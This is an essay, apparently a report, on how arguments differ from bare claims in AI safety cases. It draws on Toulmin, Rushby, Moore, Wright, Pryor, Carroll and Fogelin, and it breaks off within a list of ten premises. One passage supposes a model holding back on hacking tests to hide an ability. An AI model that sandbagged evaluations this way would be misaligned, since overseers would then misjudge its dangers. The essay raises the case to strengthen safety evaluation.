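# Sound Arguments and Bare Claims in Safety Cases

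## What are a bare claim, an argument and a safety case?

A safety case uses evidence and explicit, organised reasoning to argue that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft have written safety cases for decades. Since 2024, researchers and government bodies have also proposed them for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones available.

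Suppose a company is about to release a new AI model to anyone with a free online account, and somebody asks whether the model could cause a catastrophe. The company could simply reply, "It is safe." It could reply, "It is safe because it passed our tests." Or it could hand over a short safety case, which might run like this:

> The model, released through our online service with its present safeguards, has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Outside experts told us which abilities a model would need to cause such an event. We tested the model for those abilities and an independent team of attackers tried to draw them out, but it showed none of them. A model without those abilities cannot cause the event even if it tries. Our claim allows for a year of improvement in prompting and supporting software, and for further training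 with about a tenth of the original computing power. The claim lapses beyond either limit, and we must then write a new case.

The threshold, the kinds of evidence and the two limits follow a sketch by Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They meant it as an illustration and did not claim that such a case would be good enough for a real model. This type of reasoning, that the model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm, is called an inability argument.

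"It is safe" is a claim, a statement that someone presents as true. It is also a bare claim, because the company offers no reason to believe it beyond its own word. A listener can judge it only by how trustworthy the company seems.

The company gives an argument, though a thin one, when it says its model is safe "because it passed our tests". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. Here the only premise is that the model passed the company's tests, and the conclusion is that it is safe. The listener has to guess which tests the company used and why passing them should mean the model is safe.

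The longer answer fills in those gaps and also changes the claim, replacing "safe" with a number that applies only to one way of releasing the model and for a limited time. A critic could say what would make the new claim false, which is hard to do with "It is safe."

### Valid, sound and cogent

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. The premises need not be true, or even plausible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example of a valid argument: all toasters are made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices.

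A sound argument is valid and has only true premises. All humans are living beings, all living beings are mortal, so all humans are mortal. The conclusion of a sound argument is always true, but the reverse does not hold, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Somebody who finds a hole in a safety case has therefore not shown that the system is dangerous. (Mathematical logicians also call a whole system of rules "sound" when everything it proves is valid in their sense, which is a different matter.)

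A valid argument can still go wrong if one of its premises is faulty. The computer scientist John Rushby gives two examples in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015). In the first, all men are blue-eyed and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is blue-eyed. In the second, all men are mortal and Spiderman is a man, so Spiderman is mortal. The fault is in the general rule in the first argument and in the particular claim about Spiderman in the second. Safety cases contain both kinds of premise, since they use general rules about what follows from what as well as evidence about the system. Rushby points out that a computer program can check that an argument is valid, but only people can check the premises, by challenging and reviewing them.

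Validity is therefore easy to achieve. The company could make its second answer valid by adding the premise that every model that passes its tests is safe, but nobody would learn anything more about the model.

Most arguments outside mathematics do not guarantee their conclusions. The sun has risen in the east every day so far, which is a good reason to expect it there tomorrow but does not prove it. Philosophers call such arguments inductive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an inductive argument cogent when the premises, if true, lend the conclusion some real support. For safety cases it is more useful to call an argument cogent when it gives its audience good reason to accept a conclusion they did not already accept. Suppose a tenant believes the flat above hers is empty, and a neighbour mentions that its lights go on every evening and its bins fill up every week. That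 is a cogent argument to her that someone lives there, but not to the person living there, who already knows it. Soundness does not depend on the audience, so a circular argument, which has its conclusion among its premises, can be sound and still persuade no one who had doubts.

### Toulmin's six parts

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin attacked the assumption that any significant argument can take the form of a strict deduction. He thought that dividing an argument only into premises and conclusion grouped together parts with different functions, and he distinguished six kinds of part.

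Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, goes through Toulmin's best-known example. A speaker claims that Harry is a British subject. When a listener asks what the claim is based on, the speaker gives the grounds (Toulmin's own word was "data"), which are that Harry was born in Bermuda. The listener then asks how the claim follows from this, and the speaker gives the warrant, a rule that licenses the step. Here the rule is that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Because the rule holds only generally, the claim needs a qualifier and becomes "presumably Harry is a British subject". If the listener doubts the rule, the speaker can give its backing, here the laws on the nationality of people born in British colonies. The rebuttal is Toulmin's name for the circumstances in which the rule would not apply, for example if Harry's parents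 were foreigners or if he has since become an American.

The warrant is the part people most often leave out. It is a general rule that applies to anyone from Bermuda, not another fact about Harry. The kind of backing a warrant needs depends on the field. In Toulmin's examples, the Bermuda rule rests on statutes, the rule that a whale will be a mammal rests on a system of classification, and the rule that a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim rests on statistics.

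The AI company's statement "It is safe because it passed our tests" has a claim and grounds but no stated warrant. The missing warrant is that whatever passes these tests is safe, which is exactly what an outsider would want to dispute. The short safety case does state its warrant (a model without certain abilities cannot cause the event), and its limits on later improvement serve as rebuttals. Its backing is thin because it rests only on experts having picked the right abilities. It has no qualifier, because the figure of one in ten million is part of the claim and the company never states how confident it is in that figure. Rushby finds the same gap in engineering practice, and thinks that unless a case is deductive throughout, each step of reasoning should be marked to show whether its premises prove the conclusion or only suggest it.

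The designers of the two main notations for safety cases acknowledge Toulmin's influence, which Rushby considers unfortunate. Logic lets people check an argument's reasoning separately from its subject matter, because anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument must accept the conclusion, whatever the subject. Rushby thinks Toulmin gave this up because he had in mind fields like ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on any premises. Doubts about a machine are doubts about the world, so a safety case can state them in its premises without changing the logic. Toulmin defended his approach by saying that neat syllogisms are rare in practice, and that anyone who argues from what they know to what they are less sure of must usually allow for exceptions.

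The dispute makes fairly little difference to a reviewer, who needs to see the rule about Bermuda written down whether it is a warrant or an extra premise. But Rushby was writing mainly about aircraft software, a field with long experience and much common ground. When AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, began work on safety cases in 2024, it noted that researchers disagree strongly about how likely severe risks from frontier AI are and how well particular safety methods work. Frontier AI safety therefore looks more like the contested fields that Rushby set aside.

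### What counts as a safety case

Most later writers start from the wording of the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-056. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), part of the ministry's own safety guidance, quotes its definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and it covers a particular application in a particular environment. A separate safety case report summarises the arguments and evidence and describes progress. A system can be safe and still carry some risk. One purpose of the safety case is to document that every identified risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, a phrase from British safety law that allows cost to be considered.

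"Valid" can hardly have the logician's meaning there. According to Rushby, the engineers who developed structured safety cases knew they could not prove a system safe, if only because nobody can test every path through even a moderately large piece of software. They turned to inductive arguments instead. Because there is no generally accepted way to measure how good an inductive argument is, he concludes that evaluating a safety case is very much a matter of judgement.

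The AI Security Institute's definition is shorter. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list three things a developer needs in order to show that a system is safe: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. "Argument" has a narrower sense in that list than in logic. Rushby remarks that the word used to mean the whole construction, but people in the field now use it for the link alone, which was traditionally called the warrant. This report uses "argument" in the older, wider sense and calls the link the warrant.

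The 2024 paper that sketches an AI safety case adds two requirements that the three-part list leaves implicit. The developer must state the scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. The developer also bears the burden of proof, because the reader should assume that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. A bare claim of safety puts that burden on whoever doubts it.

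### From reactors to AI models

Safety cases developed in British industry. The nuclear industry was writing them for its designs in the 1950s, following an accident at the Windscale site in 1957. Wilkinson (2002) explains in *Safety Cases* that a nuclear plant needs a licence to operate under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, and that a standard condition of the licence is that the operator produce and maintain an adequate safety case. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases later, after the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea exploded on 6 July 1988 and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. Thompson and Taylor (2018) quote the first in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, which was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each of their installations. The resulting regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, according to the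 Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain.

Early safety cases contained less argument than the modern definition suggests. A nuclear safety case was at first a narrative about the design and the reasons for it. Rushby recounts that in the late 1970s, British engineers were considering an American type of reactor in which computers handled the emergency shutdown. They had no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they required an explicit argument that explained how the evidence met the safety goals. Even so, three researchers who studied industrial safety cases reported in 1995 that they always had to annotate and cross-reference the text to extract the argument, and that "the onus on discovering the argument was on the reader". The word "structured" did not come to mean that the writer sets out the argument step by step until the 1990s.

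AI developers quickly adopted the idea, at least on paper. AISI could cite two examples in its 2024 announcement. Anthropic's plans for more dangerous models included "affirmative cases", and Google DeepMind had made a safety case, tested by a team of attackers, one of its levels of protection. AISI also said it was not yet possible to write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the day. It repeated this more strongly in a later post, arguing that nobody yet knows how to write robust arguments that frontier AI systems are safe.

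### Two questions and three answers

If nobody can yet write a full safety case for such a system, people will debate its safety with incomplete arguments, and often neither side will be able to prove the other wrong. Does giving an argument in that situation do anything that merely claiming the conclusion does not? Are safety cases for AI systems different in kind from assurances of safety, or only longer?

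Some hold that an argument differs in kind from a bare claim. Buhl and colleagues (2024) say that a safety case is more than a collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practices, because it explains why the information is enough. A listener can only trust or distrust a bare claim, but we can ask anyone who rejects an argument which premise or step they reject.

A sceptic will reply that an argument differs from a bare claim only in form, since an argument whose premises all rest on the speaker's word is just several bare claims, which may give people more false confidence than one would. The best-known evidence comes from *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech by the judge who investigated the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft and the 14 people aboard in 2006. The aircraft's safety case used a large amount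 of paper to declare it safe but missed obvious risks. Haddon-Cave called this "paper safety", though he also thinks safety cases are invaluable when people use them properly.

It is also possible that confidence in safety comes mainly from evidence and checking, and that the argument mostly helps people see where to look. Wilkinson expects operators to prepare a safety case rigorously because they know that a competent and independent regulator will challenge it and can forbid the activity. On this view, a well-built argument that nobody checks gives little more assurance than the company's word, while an inspector who has been through the plant may give a good deal of assurance just by saying "it is safe".

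## Is soundness what separates an argument from a bare claim?

Anyone who thinks that an argument differs in kind from a bare claim has to say what the difference is, and soundness is the obvious candidate. A sound argument cannot have a false conclusion, whereas a bare claim can easily be false. But soundness is far too easy to come by. Take this argument:

> The system is safe.
>
> Therefore, the system is safe.

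"The system is safe, therefore the system is safe" is valid because its premise is also its conclusion. If the system really is safe, the argument is also sound. The same holds for "P, therefore P" whenever P is true. So every true claim has a sound argument of this form, but the argument gives nobody a reason to believe the claim.

Suppose two companies each publish those two lines, but only one has a safe system. Only that company's argument is sound. A reader can't tell which argument is sound without finding out which system is safe, and would then no longer need the argument.

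Nobody would publish those two lines, but longer arguments can have the same fault. Aristotle listed "assuming the original conclusion" among his thirteen fallacies, and Language Log's *Begging the question* notes that he also gave examples of how people disguise it. "The system is safe because it poses no unacceptable risk" only replaces "safe" with its definition. Someone could also argue that either the system is safe or the moon is a cheese, and that the moon is not a cheese, so the system is safe. This argument is sound if the system is safe, and its conclusion is not one of its premises, but the only reason to accept the first premise is a prior belief that the system is safe. More realistically, a company might argue that every model that passes its tests is safe and that this model passed. If the company trusts the tests only because it already believes this model is safe, its argument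 has the same fault.

A good argument doesn't need to be sound, either. The tenant had good reasons to think that someone lived in the flat above, but those reasons did not guarantee it, so her argument was not valid and therefore not sound.

### Begging the question

An argument begs the question when it takes for granted what it is supposed to establish. Sanford, in *Begging the Question*, explains that this is a fault because one of the main purposes of an argument is to raise the confidence someone can reasonably have in its conclusion, and a question-begging argument cannot do that. A few arguments beg the question whoever hears them, but usually it depends on what the listener already believes. An argument based on the company's tests may beg the question against a regulator who doubts the tests but not against a customer who trusts them.

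In "Petitio and the Purpose of Arguing" (1984), Frank Jackson asked what speakers achieve by giving premises. (*Petitio principii* is Latin for begging the question.) Sometimes they only draw out what the listener's beliefs already imply, which Jackson later called the "teasing out" role of argument. But speakers also offer premises that the listener has not yet accepted, and Jackson thought that the listener then borrows the speaker's evidence. The choice of premises indicates what sort of evidence that is. If a company tells us that its model failed every hacking test and so cannot hack, we learn that its confidence comes from test results and not from, say, a theory about models of that size. On Jackson's account, an argument begs the question if anyone who doubted the conclusion would have background beliefs that made the evidence for the premises worthless to them. "The system is safe,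 therefore the system is safe" does not indicate what the evidence is, so the listener can borrow no more evidence from it than from the bare claim.

Vilaró, in *A Pragmatic Definition of the Begging the Question Fallacy*, rejects the suggestion that arguing has any purpose besides rationally convincing the other party. On this view, a safety case that convinces no doubters has failed. But if Jackson is right, the doubters may still have learned from it where the company's confidence comes from, which a regulator would surely want to know.

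In *'P, therefore, P' without Circularity* (1991), Roy Sorensen defended the more surprising view that some arguments of this form are not circular. Suppose someone says, "Some arguments repeat their premise as their conclusion, so some arguments repeat their premise as their conclusion." A listener who doubted the claim has now heard an example that confirms it. Cummings draws on Sorensen's analysis to defend question-begging arguments when the only evidence that could confirm a conclusion has the same content as the conclusion. Neither exception helps the company, because saying that a system is safe does not show the listener a safe system, and plenty of other evidence could bear on whether it is safe.

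### Moore's hands

The fault is harder to find when the conclusion is not among the premises but the listener may need to accept it before the premises can support it. Philosophers often cite G. E. Moore's 1939 proof that there is a world outside our minds. Moore held up his hands and argued that here is a hand, that a hand is a material object, and that there is therefore a material world. The argument is valid and hardly anyone except a sceptic would deny the premises, yet most readers find it unsatisfying.

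Wright (2002), in *(Anti-)Sceptics Simple and Subtle*, explains why with a distinction between closure and transmission. Closure means that anyone who has grounds for the premises of an argument they know to be valid also has grounds for its conclusion. Transmission is a stronger condition. It means that someone can acquire grounds for the conclusion, perhaps for the first time, by acquiring grounds for the premises and seeing that the conclusion follows. Closure can hold while transmission fails, because a person may have had grounds for the premises only thanks to already having grounds for the conclusion. (Wright's word for such grounds is "warrant", which has nothing to do with Toulmin's warrants.)

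Evidence for a premise ordinarily transmits to the conclusion. Jones ate a large risotto of poisonous toadstools three hours ago, which is evidence that he has absorbed a lethal dose, and therefore that he will soon die. Now suppose that Jones lives in a society that holds practice elections about as often as real ones, and that he puts an X on a ballot paper. If he has voted, then an election is taking place, but the X is no better evidence that he has voted than that he has not. An observer first needs some other reason to think that the election is real, and so cannot use Jones's vote to show that it is.

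Wright gives a similar example about football. A spectator sees the ball go into the net, but knows that a film studio is nearby and that the match is as likely as not to be staged for the camera. The spectator asks a bystander, who says that the match is genuine. The spectator then has good grounds for thinking that someone has scored a goal, but the goal gives no reason beyond the bystander's word to think that the match is genuine.

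Wright thinks Moore is in the position the spectator would be in without the bystander. Moore is really relying on an experience as of a hand. That experience is evidence of a hand only if there is a material world that our senses mostly reveal to us, so Moore cannot use the hand to show that there is such a world.

Developers of AI models could make the same mistake. Suppose one of them argues as follows:

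> The model failed every test of its hacking ability. So it cannot hack. So it is not hiding an ability to hack.

The last step is valid, because nothing can hide an ability it lacks. But if the model was holding back, the failed tests do not show that it cannot hack, so a reader who suspects that it was has no reason to accept the argument's conclusion. The developer needs the equivalent of the bystander, which here would be evidence from outside the tests that the model was performing as well as it could.

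### Pryor's reply

Pryor (2004) defends Moore in *Quel est le problème de l'argument de Moore* (the French translation of "What's Wrong with Moore's Argument?"). Pryor accepts that evidence for a premise does not always support a conclusion that validly follows from it. Suppose you are 80% sure that Clio's pet is a dog, and then learn that it has no hair. This makes it more likely that the pet is an American Hairless Terrier, and every American Hairless Terrier is a dog. But it also makes it less likely that the pet is a dog, because it might well be a fish or a bird. Pryor doubts that Moore's case is like this, and he thinks Moore can gain justification for believing in an external world by reasoning as he did.

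People object that Moore's premise depends on his conclusion, and Pryor replies that several kinds of dependence are harmless. One kind is found in every valid argument, since the premises can all be true only if the conclusion is. In another kind, a person could not even be justified in believing the premise unless the conclusion were true. For example, someone might reason that they believe they exist, that anyone who believes this is justified, and that people therefore have some justified beliefs. This argument seems perfectly respectable despite the dependence.

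According to Pryor, an argument is defective if justifying its premise requires prior justification for its conclusion. For example, a man intends to walk to parking space 15 and drive home. From this intention he infers that he will do so, and he then concludes that his car will still be there when he arrives. His intention alone did not justify the prediction, because he also needed some reason to think that nobody had stolen or towed the car.

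Wright and Pryor disagree about whether Moore's argument has this fault. Pryor attributes to Wright a view he calls conservative, on which an experience of a hand justifies belief in the hand only for someone who already has justification for believing that they are not hallucinating and that there is an external world. On Pryor's own view, which is liberal, the experience is enough by itself, as long as Moore has no evidence that something is wrong. Evidence that there is no external world would weaken his belief in the hand, but he does not have to rule that possibility out first.

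Pryor supports this with an example that does not involve perception of the outside world. People who expect to feel something cold can briefly mistake a sensation of heat for one of cold. Evidence that you were making this mistake should make you less sure that you feel cold. But you can be justified in believing that you feel cold without first ruling the mistake out, and if you really do feel cold, and notice it, you can infer that you are not making the mistake. If that reasoning is acceptable, a reasoner doesn't always have to establish a conclusion beforehand, even when its being false would undermine the premise.

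The conservative view also has a serious problem, because if perception is evidence only for people who already have evidence against the sceptic, it is hard to see where they could have got that earlier evidence except from perception. 1000-Word Philosophy's *G. E. Moore’s Proof of an External World* (2021) presents this as the main worry about conservatism. Wright's answer, as Pryor reports it, is that everybody has justification by default, without having earned it, for believing that they are not hallucinating. Pryor thinks that avoiding scepticism requires being liberal about at least some hypotheses of this kind, so anyone who rejects his liberalism about perception must say what is wrong with it in particular.

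Pryor does make one large concession. The philosopher Stewart Cohen imagined telling his son that he could see a table was red. The boy asks how he knows it isn't a white table under red lights, and Cohen replies that the table is red, so it can't be white with red lights on it. Pryor agrees that this won't satisfy the boy, and that nobody who doubts the conclusion of such an argument can use it to reason their way out of the doubt. Moore's argument can add to the justification of someone who has no such doubts, but it can't persuade someone who has them.

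The dispute is still open. *Warrant Transmission and Entitlement* (Wright, 2012) reports general agreement that transmission can fail, but no such agreement that it fails in Moore's proof. *Reflections on Moore's 'Proof'* (McBride, 2017) denies that Wright's position has any advantage over Pryor's. *So Was Moore Basically Right* (Wright, 2025) raises doubts about Adam Leite's rival attempt to answer the sceptic using only ordinary background information.

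Developers can write safety cases without settling this dispute. They write them largely for people who have doubts, and even Pryor thinks that Moore's kind of argument fails with such people. His liberalism also has limits. He says that seeing men in blue uniforms does not on its own justify believing that the police have arrived, because the onlooker also needs reason to think that such men are likely to be police. A test score is much more like the blue uniform than like the sight of a hand, so on either view the developer needs a separate reason to think that a model that fails the test lacks the ability.

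### The Tortoise's notebook

A developer who took all this to heart might try to write down everything the argument relies on, including every warrant. Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 that nobody could ever finish. In *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*, the Tortoise gets Achilles to write three statements in a notebook. In slightly simpler words, they are:

> (A) Two things that are equal to a third thing are equal to each other.
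>
> (B) These two sides of the triangle are both equal to a third thing.
>
> (Z) These two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B, but not that Z follows from them, and challenges Achilles to force it by logic to accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept a further statement, C, which is that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees once Achilles has written C down, but somebody might accept all three premises and still not see that Z follows. So Achilles adds D, which is that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D, then points out that they will need E. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles is still writing, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

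Carroll's paper is now a classic, but no logician replied to it in his lifetime (Abeles and Moktefi, 2017, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*). The usual lesson drawn from it is that a rule of inference is not another premise. Someone who accepts the premises still has to draw the conclusion, and adding more premises doesn't remove that step. Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, concluded that learning to infer is "learning to do something". Every argument therefore includes at least one step that the speaker takes without arguing for it.

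Some philosophers think an argument can justify a basic rule of inference even if it uses that rule. But *Knowledge of Validity* points out that they do not recommend such an argument against a sceptic who refuses to follow the rule. They claim only that people who already follow the rule can justify their own practice this way. Pryor makes much the same concession about Moore.

A safety case can offer more than the bare claim "It is safe", even though every argument rests on something unargued. Achilles's extra premises are a special case. C is a truth of logic that adds nothing to A and B, and anyone who refused to reason that way could not argue against a safety case either. The company's missing warrant, that whatever passes its tests is safe, is a claim about the world and may well be false. Writing it down once gives a critic something to attack. The Tortoise's regress starts only with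 the further statement that safety follows from the warrant and the test results. Arguments differ in whether they stop at a premise nobody really doubts or at the very point in dispute.

### Disputed premises

A company may believe that its argument is sound, but it can't settle anything by saying so. Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument must also reject at least one premise to avoid contradicting themselves. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is safe. If all the premises of a valid argument for its safety are true, then the model is safe, so the critic can't consistently think there is more than a 30% chance that they are all true. If there are two premises, the critic must give at least one of them a 65% chance or less.

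If the company replies that its argument is sound, it is claiming that the argument is valid and all its premises are true, and therefore that the model is safe. This repeats the disputed claim and adds to it, still with only the company's word as support. (Computer scientists also call a checking procedure "sound" if it rarely or never passes a false claim, which is a different property.) The critic can argue just as validly that because the model is dangerous, some premise must be false. Logic alone doesn't determine which of the two arguments to accept, and if the company and the critic also lack the shared background commitments that could decide it, they are in a deep disagreement.

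The company's argument is still useful, because the critic now has to choose a premise to doubt. Perhaps the experts left a dangerous ability off their list, or the independent attackers did not try hard enough to draw the abilities out. Both are narrower questions than whether the model is safe, and someone could investigate them.

### What a plain assertion commits a speaker to

Even a bare claim carries obligations. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom held that people who assert something commit themselves to giving reasons for it if properly challenged. They also entitle others to repeat it and to refer any challenge back to them. Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), proposed a stricter rule, that one should assert only what one knows. Under this rule, someone who holds one ticket in a million-ticket lottery should not flatly say that it has lost before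 hearing the result, even though it almost certainly has. A company that calls its system safe based on a guess breaks the same rule, even if the guess is right.

So a company that says "It is safe" is already obliged to give its listeners reasons, and giving an argument meets part of that obligation. It also creates new obligations, because each premise is another assertion that someone can challenge. To that extent, the sceptic is right that an argument from unsupported premises is just several bare claims, but several bare claims can be easier to check than one. If the company says that an independent team spent three weeks trying to draw out the model's dangerous abilities, any member of the team can contradict it, whereas "It is safe" can go unrefuted for years.

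### Independent support and exposure to challenge

A useful argument differs from a bare claim in that its premises have independent support and are open to specific challenge. A premise has independent support if someone could have good reason to accept it without first accepting the conclusion. It is open to specific challenge if a critic can single it out and say what would show it to be false. In "The system is safe, therefore the system is safe", the premise has no independent support and is exactly as open to challenge as the conclusion, because the two are the same claim.

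An argument can have independent support without being open to challenge, or be open to challenge without having support. A company with excellent but secret test results has independent support for its premises, but outsiders cannot challenge results they have never seen. If a company makes up a precise failure rate, outsiders can challenge the number, but the company has no evidence for it. Both properties come in degrees, and neither depends on how long the document is or whether its premises are numbered. "The outside team failed in all 400 of its attempts, and here are the logs" has more of both than a hundred pages of premises that all depend on the company's confidence in its own model.

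## What can an argument achieve when the dispute cannot be settled?

A critic who doubts a premise can ask the company to defend it, and can then question the premises of that defence too. The ancient sceptics thought that nobody could end such questioning satisfactorily. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician of about the second century AD, recorded the patterns of argument they used to make people suspend judgement. Three of these patterns make up what philosophers now call Agrippa's trilemma, after the sceptic who is supposed to have devised them. Anyone who keeps answering "How do you know?" must go on giving new reasons for ever, return to one already given, or stop at something they merely assume.

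Suppose the company says that its model lacks a dangerous ability because it failed the tests. If we ask how the company knows that the tests work, it could describe some tests of the tests, and we could ask about those. It could say that the tests must work because they gave the right result for this model, which is a circle. Or it could say that its engineers are sure of it, and stop there. (Carroll's Tortoise started a different regress, about the steps of an argument and not the evidence for its premises.)

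The trilemma applies equally to the critic's claim that the model is dangerous, and to every other belief, so it can't support either side. It shows that no argument can prove all its own premises, but people in a dispute rarely need that. They need to trace their reasons back to something they both already accept, and the trilemma becomes a practical problem only when they can't do so.

### Fogelin's pessimism

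Fogelin (1985), in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, argued that some disputes cannot be settled. He begins with two shoppers. One wants to pick up the fish last, and the other wants to go to the supermarket last so that the ice cream doesn't melt. They can argue about this because they agree on nearly everything else, including the local roads and the merits of fresh fish, and they also agree on how to settle questions of fact. Two baseball fans who disagree about which player hit more triples can look it up, and Fogelin thinks talking to anyone who won't accept the record book is a waste of time.

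Fogelin took the underlying idea from *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein's notes from his last years. Wittgenstein thought that we can doubt some things only because we don't doubt others, which he compared to the hinges on which a door turns. Fogelin calls a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash between such basic commitments. Arguing means appealing to common ground, so in his view people who have none cannot really argue at all, let alone win, though they may still use the language of argument.

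A dispute can be heated or endless without being deep. When we call someone pig-headed, we accuse them of ignoring reasons they would accept in a calmer moment, so we assume common ground. In a deep disagreement, both sides may be careful, consistent and unbiased. Fogelin's main example is the American dispute over affirmative action quotas. Opponents say quotas help some people who never suffered discrimination and burden others who never gained from it. Supporters reply that one group wronged another, and that the debt is between the groups. The two sides could agree about all the history and statistics and still disagree about whether a group can have a moral claim.

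Fogelin thinks that if they stated these underlying principles and argued about them directly, they would find a whole system of beliefs and habits behind each one, with every part supporting the others. He quotes Wittgenstein's remark that "At the end of reasons comes persuasion", and concludes that some important disagreements are by their nature "not subject to rational resolution", though he doesn't claim there are many.

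Most disputes about whether a machine is safe do not look deep in this sense. Two engineers who disagree about whether a test would have revealed a fault are missing some of the facts, and they would agree if they had them all. A dispute over how much risk is acceptable is more likely to be deep. Fogelin notes that deep disagreements can also come from different preferences. Two people could agree that a system has a one in a million chance of killing someone and still disagree about whether to switch it on.

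### Narrowing the gap, or suspending judgement

A year later, in the first published reply, Lugg (1986, *Deep Disagreement and Informal logic*) pointed out that Fogelin treats people as sharing either enough to settle their dispute or too little to argue. The interesting cases lie in between, such as disputes about abortion or quotas, where people share a great deal and do argue, sometimes very well.

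Lugg also thinks Fogelin is wrong to treat agreement as something people need before they argue, since they often reach it by arguing. Each side can reveal unexpected strengths in its own position and weaknesses in the other's, and can find that it has to make concessions. He adds that refusing to retreat to neutral ground does not in itself beg the question. People beg the question only if they answer a criticism by repeating what the critic has already challenged, and they can offer new reasons instead.

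Lugg did not guarantee that this would work, but he thought the debate over quotas had already moved towards a position that both sides could accept for a time. The debate was still going in 2023, when the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions, and it continued after the ruling. His example therefore gives only weak support to the hope that argument brings people closer to agreement, though it doesn't refute the more modest claim that they learn something by arguing.

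Feldman argues in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* (2005) that a rational resolution to a disagreement is available if there is some way of presenting the arguments and evidence that *should* lead the parties to agree. Whether they actually end up agreeing can't be the test, because people sometimes give in to bad arguments or hold out against good ones.

Two people can also resolve a disagreement by both suspending judgement, without finding out who was right. Suppose they disagree about who won baseball's World Series in 1955. One trusted encyclopedia supports one of them, and an equally trusted one supports the other. Until they have some reason to prefer one book, neither should hold an opinion about who won, whichever book they read first. Feldman thinks the same applies to the moral standing of groups. Both sides should accept the view the evidence favours,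 or suspend judgement if it favours neither.

Feldman considers the objection that each side may have evidence it can't share. He replies that people can at least report having such evidence, and that the report has much the same force for the listener. He also considers whether the same evidence might permit more than one reasonable opinion. If so, he says, each side should recognise that the other's opinion is reasonable too, and it is then hard to see what they still disagree about.

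Feldman's answer to Fogelin works partly because he has changed the question. Henderson (2020) points out that Fogelin can be read as concerned mainly with the role of common ground in argument. On that reading, Feldman's answer damages Fogelin's position less than it seems to, since people who suspend judgement because they share no common ground still have none. Turner and Larry Wright (not the Wright of the arguments about Moore's hands) similarly separate Fogelin's modest claim, that argument cannot resolve some disputes, from his more radical one, that nothing rational can. Feldman's examples count mostly against the radical claim.

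Suspending judgement doesn't tell anyone what to do, and Feldman admits that governments have to adopt policies anyway. The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Reviewers who suspend judgement in effect refuse permission if the developer must show that its system is safe, but the same reviewers, with the same doubts, would let it through if objectors had to show that it was dangerous.

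### Hinges

Later writers asked whether Fogelin had drawn the right conclusion from Wittgenstein's hinges. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Wittgenstein and Deep Disagreement* gives the example of a Young Earth Creationist, for whom the authority of the Bible is a hinge. Hinges allow other things to count as evidence but have no grounds themselves, so in terms of the trilemma they are where reasons stop. If the creationist's opponent has different hinges, both can reason well by their own standards, but neither can persuade the other.

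Pritchard (2021), in *Wittgensteinian Hinge Epistemology and Deep Disagreement*, accepts that nobody holds their hinges for reasons, but denies that this cuts people off from each other. In his view, all our particular hinges express a single general commitment, the "über hinge commitment", that we are not radically and fundamentally wrong in our beliefs. One person is certain that she is speaking English and another that he is speaking Chinese, but on this view they share the same certainty, applied to different lives.

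A hinge can also stop being one when a person's other beliefs change. Normally it would be absurd to check whether you have hands, but someone waking up in hospital after a serious car accident might sensibly look. People today are certain they have never been to the moon. If space travel became common, they might have to think about it, much as Pritchard is only fairly certain he has never been to Norwich. A direct attack on a hinge achieves nothing, but an opponent can argue about the beliefs around it, and the hinge may eventually change. Pritchard calls this a "side-on" way of resolving a dispute.

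The examples about names and languages are suspiciously easy, because nobody quarrels with a Chinese speaker for not speaking English. Gariazzo makes a related objection in *Against Pritchard's refutation of epistemic relativism*, arguing that the disagreements Pritchard resolves are resolvable because of special features that other deep disagreements lack. In *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement*, Godden defends the more limited claim that reason sometimes helps resolve deep disagreements, and takes most of the supporting cases from Wittgenstein. The examples seem to establish little beyond this limited claim.

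### One premise in ten

None of these philosophers shows that argument can settle every dispute, but it can be useful without doing so. Suppose a company wants to release a model for a year, and claims that nobody will be able to use it to cause a certain catastrophe in that time. It gives ten premises:

> 1. The model we tested is the one we are releasing.
> 2. People can use it only through our online service.
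> 3. Users cannot train it through that service.
> 4. We will not change it during the year.
> 5. Nobody can use a model to cause the catastrophe unless it has at least one of five abilities.
> 6. Our model failed every test of those abilities.
> 7. An outside team tried for six weeks to get the model to show any of these abilities, and failed.
> 8. Any model with one of the abilities would have passed a test or shown the ability to the team by then.
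> 9. Better prompts and software will improve the model no more over the year than 10% more training would.
> 10. A copy with 10% more training also failed the tests, and the team could not get it to show any of the abilities.

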